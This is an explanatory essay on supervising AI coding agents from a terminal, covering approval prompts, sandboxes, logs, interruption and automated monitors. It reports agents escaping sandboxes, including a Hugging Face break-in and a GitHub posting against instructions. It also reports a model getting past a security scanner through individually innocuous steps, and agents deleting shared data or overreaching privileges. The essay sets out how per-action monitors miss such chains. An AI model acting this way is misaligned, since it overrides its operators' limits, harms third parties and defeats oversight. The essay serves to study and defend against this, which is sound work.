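# Supervising AI Systems Through a Terminal, and What Happens When Operators Cannot See

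## What an operator at a terminal can see and do

Programmers and AI researchers do much of their work in a terminal, a text window where a person types commands and the computer prints the results. Many now also use it to supervise AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a file editor. An agent's operator is the person who runs it, is responsible for supervising it, and has direct access to the machine it runs on. The operator reads commands as they scroll past, approves or refuses some of them, and stops the agent when something looks wrong. How much control this gives the operator depends on what the terminal displays, which is less than a newcomer might expect.

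### Commands, processes and privileges

A command starts a process, which is a running program. That process can start child processes, which can start others, so one typed line may start dozens. Each process normally has the privileges of the user account that launched it, so it can read or change the same files and use the same stored passwords and keys. An administrator's account can do almost anything on its machine.

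When a process ends, it returns a small number called its exit status. By convention, zero means that the program finished without reporting an error. Many programs also keep logs, which are files that record events as they happen, but only the events that programmers chose in advance. The operator can list the running processes, read the logs, and interrupt or kill a process from the keyboard. Killing a process does not undo what it has done, and its child processes may keep running.

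A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a harness turns that text into action. It gives the model its instructions, carries out what the model requests and shows the operator what happened. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical harness, and the model inside it is called Claude. Each request to act, such as to run a command or edit a file, is a tool call. The harness executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of the instruction "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A longer task can chain dozens of such actions, and Claude Code can run any command that the operator could.

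An approval prompt is a pause in that loop. In Anthropic's example from Claude Code, a box shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question whether to proceed. The operator can answer yes, answer no, switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or answer yes and tell the harness not to ask again about commands that begin the same way. The last option saves a rule that applies to future sessions on the same project, so one keystroke can remove a whole group of commands from the operator's view. Answering no generally stops the agent's turn, but if the operator adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason and the agent keeps working.

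Most Claude Code users no longer start with prompts of this kind. In recent versions, a terminal session starts in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a classifier (software that sorts actions into risky and harmless) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. An operator who wants to approve file edits and commands one at a time must choose manual mode. Even in that mode, a built-in set of commands that only read files normally runs without a prompt.

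Operators can also restrict an agent before it starts, using permission rules or a sandbox. Permission rules allow or deny particular commands, but Anthropic warns that they match the text of a command and are not a security boundary around the program itself. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. In Claude Code, according to a University of Vermont guide, the harness applies permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and all its child processes, whatever the command tries to do. The sandbox does not cover the harness's built-in tool for reading files, so the operator needs a permission rule to restrict that tool.

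An operator who wants to know what an agent did and why can read two kinds of text. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, which Claude Code writes to a file on the operator's machine. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the operator can reverse the edit. These copies don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases, so refusing such an action helps only if the operator does it before the action runs.

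### Training runs, evaluations and coding agents

Research staff supervise agents in three settings, and the job differs a good deal between them. Most of what outsiders know about two of them came out after one failure. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings before the break-in. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also explains how its staff set up such work.

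In a training run, staff change the model itself. Under reinforcement learning, the method discussed in OpenAI's account, the model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. The agents' commands run in sandboxes, which at OpenAI are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The operator makes the main decisions early: which tasks to set, whether a sandbox has internet access, and whether agents may exchange messages. After that, the operator follows the run through measurements and alerts, and can halt it. OpenAI used monitors, software that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning, to search chains of thought and chart how often particular kinds of misbehaviour occurred over a training run.

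An evaluation measures what a model can do. The operator chooses the tasks, the safeguards and the program that scores the answers, then starts the run, stops it if something goes wrong, and reads the results. The operator may deliberately use fewer safeguards than a public product has, as OpenAI did in its cybersecurity evaluations to find out what the models were capable of. One of these evaluations, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. Reading one transcript per task, at ten minutes each, would take an operator about 150 hours, so in practice a person or a program has to select which transcripts people read.

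Supervising an internal coding agent comes closest to the picture of a person watching a screen. An employee asks the agent to change the company's own software, answers its prompts, reads the changes and decides whether to add them to the shared code. But Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, reports that a colleague can have seven agent terminals open at once. He accepts that the arrangement works but calls it a "remarkably poor" interface, because the person cannot really see what each agent is doing or how a decision in one terminal affects the work in another.

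### A failing test, and a script

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result. The agent runs the test, reads the error and finds that the stored data the test depends on is out of date. The project contains a script, a file of commands that run in order, for rebuilding that data. The agent requests permission to run the script, and the harness pauses because it is in manual mode.

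The screen now shows a short description, such as "Rebuild the test data", and the command, `scripts/rebuild_data.sh`. The operator approves. A few lines of output appear, the script returns an exit status of zero, the agent runs the test again, and it passes. What the operator could have learned at each point looks like this:

| | On the screen before approval | In the transcript or log afterwards |
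|---|---|---|
| The command | Yes | Usually |
| The script's output and exit status | No, it has not run yet | Usually |
| The script's contents | Only if someone opens the file | Only if the agent read or wrote the file |
| The processes the script starts | No | Not necessarily |
| Its network connections | No | Not necessarily |

The lower rows matter most for safety. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a system for recording agents' actions on a machine, includes a case very close to this one. An instruction file directs an agent to refresh some stored data with a script that turns out to be malicious. The agent's record shows one tool call with an exit status of zero, while the operating system logs show that the script launched a program that sent files to an outside address. The agent's record was accurate, since the script did finish without an error, but it covered only the command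 and not the harmful program that the command set off.

Ordinary logging does not close this gap by itself. Claude Code can export a record of each prompt and tool result to a central log, but Anthropic explains that a program the agent launches appears there in detail only if the program emits its own records. Such a program also does not inherit the harness's logging settings. The exported log can hold even less than the screen showed. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that the export is off until someone enables it, and that by default it omits the prompts and the details of tool calls. The default log records only the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether a person or a setting approved it. *Soei* (2026), a paper on making coding agents' work traceable, describes the session logs that coding tools keep on the user's machine as incomplete,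 different for each vendor, and liable to change format without notice.

Operating system records would fill in the lower rows of the table, but *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tradeoff. Tools that trace the agent's own application cannot follow what happens outside its process. Tools that trace the operating system record every file opened and every program started, but not the purpose, so their records alone cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. Someone has to combine the two kinds of records.

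The operator in the example had a simpler remedy, which was to read the script before answering. That takes a minute or two if the script is short and does not call other programs. Whether people do this during a working day is an empirical question.

### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee agents. The one-to-one video interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers included only people who used agents at least weekly for professional work; 12 of the 17 used them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewer did not define oversight and asked what participants did before, during and after an agent's work. The researchers identified four forms of oversight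 in the transcripts, one of which hardly any participants practised.

Developers can exercise some control in advance by giving an agent instructions and limits before handing it a task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset in the project. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over the agent's operation whatever they did, partly because they had little information about how it worked. One had received an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had probably chosen the model too.

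Developers then draft a plan with the agent, break the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they want. It is hard to know how much to spell out. With too little detail, the agent misreads the goal or overlooks a constraint that a human colleague would infer, but explaining everything can take more effort than the agent saves.

Participants rarely did real-time monitoring, which means watching the agent work and stepping in. Most never deliberately checked the agent's reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that was taking too long. One participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and complained that it still sounded confident. Correcting an agent partway through did not work well either. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite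 the request and start again.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing the code afterwards. Developers were slow to understand code they had not written, there was a lot of it, and each correction by the agent could touch several places and force them to reread everything. One participant still approved every line. Many relied on shortcuts: they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, trusted it on libraries and languages they did not know, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That last shortcut is worth very little in the test-repair example, because the agent had been told to make the test pass, and the operator cannot tell from a passing test what else the script did.

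These findings may not generalize far. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere were bound by confidentiality agreements and hesitated to talk. All of them described their own habits, and nobody observed them at work. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is a main reason they seldom watched, since a quick job leaves little to watch and a later check seemed enough. If agents ran for hours or days, people might become more vigilant or might find watching hopeless, and we can't tell which from these interviews. Still, these experienced users, who had good tools and good reason to know the risks, reported doing most of their supervising before and after the agent acted.

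### Five roles and three views

An agent's developer partly decides how closely a person is involved in its work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, so even a very capable agent can be built to consult its user before every step. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. "Operator" here means only the most hands-on role, which is narrower than its usual meaning in this field. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves.

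In the test repair, a user acting as operator works out the fix and asks the agent for suggestions. A collaborator shares the work, perhaps fixing the code while the agent rebuilds the data, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and acts but asks for guidance, such as whether the test or the code is at fault. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for something consequential, such as running the script. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues see a particular danger in the approver's role, where a disengaged user may start approving whatever appears. Claude Code's auto mode falls somewhere between approver and observer, because software makes most of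 the decisions but the person can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised and do little damage. Supervising an agent is therefore different from restricting what it can do, and the disagreement about how people should keep control is largely about which to use.

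Some people argue that a person should approve an agent's consequential actions and be able to interrupt it at any moment, because only a person can judge whether an action is acceptable in its context and answer for it. Supporters of automated monitoring reply that nobody can read everything agents do. They would have software, often another AI model, review the actions and the reasoning, block what is plainly dangerous and alert a person to the rest. Those who favour restriction distrust both kinds of reviewer and would first limit what the system can reach, through sandboxes and narrow privileges, so that a reviewer's mistake does little harm. Claude Code contains a version of all three approaches, and hardly anyone proposes using just one. The three groups disagree about which approach to rely on when the others fail.

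These views differ on four questions. The first is whether people or monitors catch a dangerous action when shown it. If operators approve nearly everything, the case for approval prompts is weak, and a monitor that misses the same actions is no improvement. The second is whether the record shows what the system did. A person or monitor reading only the agent's transcript would have approved the script in *AgentSpy*. The third is whether a warning leads anyone to stop the system in time, which depends on who receives the alert and what they have the authority to shut down. The fourth is whether humans are still in control when software makes the decision. An operator in auto mode may have full authority over the agent and never see the command that the classifier approved.

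## The case for a person who approves or interrupts

People who want a human in charge of an agent want that person either to approve its actions or to interrupt it when necessary. In the first case, the agent pauses before each consequential action and the operator decides whether it runs, which requires good judgment about single actions, perhaps dozens of times a day. In the second, the agent works without pausing while the operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong, so the operator has to notice trouble in time.

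### Approval before the action runs

Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every action, so permission rules determine which ones reach the operator. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness pause for approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. A developer might allow the command that runs the tests, require a prompt before the agent sends code to a shared server, and deny any change to the settings of a live website. When two rules conflict, the stricter one must apply, or a single broad allow rule would override the ask and deny rules.

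The main reason to ask a person is that the operator knows the purpose and context of the work. Whether a command is acceptable often depends on facts that the command does not contain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Programmers routinely publish files on such sites, so only someone who knew that the report was internal would see the problem. Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt, which shows that software can use such knowledge too. But somebody has to supply it, and operators know a great deal about their projects that nobody has written down.

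Refusing an action before it runs can also prevent damage that the operator could not undo later. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, sampled from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, were judged irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 tool calls per task would need approval for an irreversible action about twice in every five tasks. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic often could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, it suggests that a person could approve the actions that matter most without approving hundreds of others.

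Finally, someone has to answer for the result. The developer who still approved every line told Dhanorkar and colleagues that decisions made in meetings depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design didn't matter. Both matched their scrutiny to what they would have to answer for, and the EU's AI Act expects something similar of the people who oversee high-risk systems. This argument is weaker when operators approve commands without understanding them, because they can take the blame afterwards but haven't prevented any harm.

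### Plans and prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

This gap suggests that people judge plans better than permission requests, perhaps because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the operator can compare that with what he or she wanted. To judge a prompt to run `scripts/rebuild_data.sh`, the operator has to know what the program will do to the machine, which most people can't tell without opening the file. Timing may also matter, since a plan tends to arrive when the operator has just been thinking about the task, while permission requests arrive throughout the work, often when the operator is busy with something else.

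The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't show that they have good judgment about safety. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because another design would be easier to maintain. And most permission requests concern harmless commands, so even a very careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Testing people's judgment requires showing them actions known to be dangerous. When Anthropic did so, its paid testers stopped only about one in seven.

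Developers also seem to prefer being consulted at this level. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Reviewing plans helps more with understanding than with bugs, since the code that carries out a good plan can still contain them.

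Plan review can also miss dangerous commands. In the test-repair example, an operator could reasonably approve a plan to rebuild the stored data even if the rebuild script were malicious. Plan review can catch a wrong goal or a bad approach, but it doesn't replace approval for particular actions.

In the strongest version of approval, a person reviews the plan and then also approves the few actions whose effects would be serious or hard to reverse. Anthropic's advice comes fairly close to this. It argues for replacing routine prompts with a classifier, but in the same article it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

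Many users have moved far from this arrangement. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` permits almost anything, even though it covers only the programming language Python, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

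Critics of approval prompts take these numbers as proof that the method fails. Supporters can reply that the numbers only reflect what happens when a harness asks for approval too often. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If the harness asked a tenth as often, people might read what they approved. As far as I know, none of these figures settles the matter, because a user who has seen fifty harmless prompts may read differently from one who sees two serious ones.

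If a system asks for approval less often, someone must also choose the few actions that still need it. A developer who writes a permission rule makes that choice in advance, and it can go out of date. For example, a script that was harmless when the developer allowed it can become destructive after someone edits it.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

People were interrupting automated machines before coding agents existed. In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine with its own sensors and computer works by itself for short periods. A person sets the goal, watches from a distance, and occasionally takes over or gives new instructions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined this arrangement for remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator could program one mechanical arm of the period to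 unscrew a nut by gripping, turning and pulling, then turning again if the nut still resisted. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

A developer who gives a coding agent a goal, watches the output and presses a key to interrupt is doing much the same job. A known drawback is that it is difficult to stay alert. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

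Anthropic's autonomy study suggests that as developers gain experience, they shift from approving the agent's actions to interrupting it when needed. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

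Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A newcomer who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it needs redirection. The company concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer prompts, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

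This evidence is limited because most of the interruptions look like ordinary steering of the work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the requirements. Some corrections may have prevented harm, and Anthropic's list of reasons is not exhaustive. But a developer who is good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task can still miss a command that leaks a password.

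The rise has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have just been changing a setting they disliked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that the rise is also modest. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

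That may be fine for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns are more worrying. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. It treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement.

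An agent can make supervision easier by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking depends on the model recognising that it is unsure, so it doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

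### Learning when to ask

Full auto-approval removes every prompt, including those a developer might have wanted to keep. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a terminal coding agent, to loosen control more selectively. It learns from a developer's past decisions which actions it should still ask about.

Hedwig first checks each proposed action against hard constraints that the model cannot override, such as a rule against writing to the live settings folder. If no constraint applies, Hedwig describes the action with 13 measurements, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, a standard method called logistic regression. It adjusts the weights after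 every decision the developer makes.

In the demonstration by Shukla and colleagues, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig flagged them for the developer to inspect afterwards. Hedwig asked the developer live only when a score was below 0.20. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file again, while three refusals of changes to a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask. The developer can also withdraw trust from one part of a project without erasing what else Hedwig has learned.

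The evidence that this works is thin. The researchers ran each condition once, with no human participants, and describe the results as illustrative. They gave Hedwig an invented history of a cautious developer and had it complete two small programming tasks, with 11 write operations in all. Another AI model judged that four of the operations needed the developer's attention. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, the AI judge found that no questions were necessary, but Hedwig still asked four, while Claude Code asked none.

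A more basic difficulty is that Hedwig learns from approvals, and people often approve out of habit. In the evaluation, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer questions, and it skipped its check on low-risk plans. A developer who approved at the average Claude Code user's rate of 97% would exceed that threshold. Hedwig could then remove some of the plan reviews, where people push back most, because the developer had approved prompts they barely read. Security-sensitive changes still prevent Hedwig from skipping the check, and it records how carefully the developer reviews changes. These measures offer some protection, but a study with real users is needed to show whether they are enough.

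### How many agents one person can supervise

Fewer questions per agent allow one person to run more agents, and research on robots offers a way to estimate how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work is mental and hard to time.) The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is then:

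interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes up a sixth of the operator's time, the operator can handle six. The number of robots per operator, which they call fan-out, is therefore the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The fan-out is (20 + 4) / 4, or 6 agents. After helping the first agent, the operator spends 20 minutes on the other five, 4 minutes each, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

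Greater autonomy does not always raise fan-out. If a new agent could run for 40 minutes but took 10 minutes to brief and review, the fan-out would be (40 + 10) / 10, or 5. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about robots that need elaborate instructions. They also expect interaction time to grow as the operator takes on more robots, because the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what it has been doing. They think regaining context is probably the largest limit on fan-out. Operators who switch between several terminals face the same problem.

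The six-agent schedule also keeps the operator busy for all 24 minutes of every cycle, and it works only if the agents need help at evenly spaced times. If two need help at once, one waits 4 minutes. If all six do, the last waits 20. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) distinguishes three delays: the wait in a queue, the time the operator takes to understand and solve a problem, and the time before the operator responds to a new situation. If waiting in the queue and waiting to be noticed together add 4 minutes to each 4-minute visit, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to (20 + 8) / 8, or 3.5.

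*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found a larger effect in simulations of one person controlling several unmanned aircraft. Including waiting times cut the number of aircraft one person was predicted to handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only by exception, the number fell by 36%. The same reductions would cut the six coding agents to about two and just under four, respectively. These figures only illustrate the possible scale of the effect, since supervising coding agents may differ from supervising aircraft.

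The safety risk of waiting depends on what the agent does in the meantime. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example stops when it reaches an obstacle, so neglecting it wastes little more than time. A coding agent that has gone wrong may keep working and look productive. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. It is doing well by the usual measure of progress, and only someone who sees the wider situation knows that it needs help.

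The formula therefore assumes that the operator knows when attention is needed. Twenty minutes of neglect time is an average, and a particular agent may go wrong in the third minute. Olsen and Goodrich compare the operator's choice to that of a security guard with many cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can slip past between views. If the guard searches all the pictures, each additional camera makes the search longer. If software picks the pictures with the most movement, the guard watches trees waving in the car park on a windy night. An operator who relies on software to choose among six terminals has this last problem, and may not look at a failing agent until the software flags it.

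## The case for automated monitors that alert a person

An operator with six terminals already needs something to show which one to look at. Advocates of automated monitoring would give that job to software that reads everything and alerts a person only when a case needs human attention.

The main argument for automated monitors is volume. At ten seconds each, a million agent actions would take one person about 2,800 hours to read. A monitor can check them as they happen, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison, its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Engineers can also improve a monitor by rerunning it on last month's recorded sessions, seeing what it missed, changing its instructions and repeating the test, which they can't do with a busy colleague.

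A separate reviewer may also be more trustworthy than the agent's own caution. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that an agent's job is to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A reviewer that only decides whether an action should run is not under pressure to finish the task.

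Monitors differ mainly in what they read. Some judge one action at a time, while others judge the whole sequence of an agent's steps on a task, called a trajectory. Some also read the agent's chain of thought.

### Judging each action before it runs

Claude Code's auto mode judges actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a log the company kept of cases in which Claude went too far. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, from a shared server. In others, it copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

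Many tool calls never reach the classifier. The harness lets the agent read and search files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the operator can review them in the project's version history. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and attempts to launch other agents. When auto mode starts, the harness also sets aside very broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review.

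The classifier is a Claude model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. Withholding the results protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a file or web page. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

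The review has two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security, then considers the permitted exceptions and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion on the shared server, and a request to "cancel my job" doesn't permit deleting whichever job has the most similar name.

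After a block, the tool call returns the refusal and the reason for it to the agent, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent then carries on, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, and the operator may not have to do anything. The harness returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If Claude Code is running in the background with nobody at the terminal, the harness ends the process instead.

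Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One was the attempt to publish an internal report. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Anthropic chose these examples, so they can't show how often the classifier fails. But the mass deletion is a strong argument for automatic review, because an operator who had left a long session running might have learned of it only when the jobs disappeared.

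Under this design, the classifier can't always see the script it is judging, which matters in the test-repair example. If the agent wrote `scripts/rebuild_data.sh` during the session, the classifier has the contents, because writing the file was a tool call. If the script was already in the project and the agent only read it, the contents came back as a tool result, which the classifier does not receive. The classifier would probably approve a malicious script in that case, since the user asked for a repair and the command looks like part of one. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, but that wouldn't reveal what a script does.

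Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments. By August, the company had also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even when the user asks, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, the operator has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps too.

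### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a monitor more sparingly. In its standard setup, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands, but has no network access. It must ask permission to do anything else, and in the ordinary mode it asks a person. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a separate agent instead. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it.

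Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person approving by hand would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. The ratio depends on the work and on how strict the sandbox is, but even a much smaller reduction would make a substantial difference to the operator's workday.

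Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer properly, so the researchers also used artificial ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included other kinds of injected action, such as deleting or tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

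This approach relies heavily on the sandbox, because about 93% of the actions in the illustration had no reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent. People and programs that attacked the reviewer to test it for weaknesses also misled it into approving some commands. The researchers therefore recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside this approach, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

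OpenAI tested auto-review on a harder case after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluations involved had run without auto-review, so the company applied it afterwards to some of the recorded sessions. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and they can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. The agents were unusually persistent and might have tried something else.

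### When acceptable steps add up

A persistent agent can also get past a reviewer that looks at one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

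In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

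A second case shows why it is hard to judge actions one at a time. While solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. It said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner.

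Claude Code's classifier would have had some of the relevant context, since it receives the earlier tool calls in a session. However, it evaluates one action at a time and never receives the agent's own text. Leaving out that text prevents an agent from arguing its way to approval, but in this case it would also have hidden the agent's plain admission from the classifier.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a trajectory monitor, which reads the session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm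 was false.

In this design, the user decides whether the agent's work over the past several hours is heading somewhere acceptable. This is a better question than the one in an approval prompt. Answering it is closer to reviewing a plan than to judging a shell command, and the user knows that something specific triggered it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

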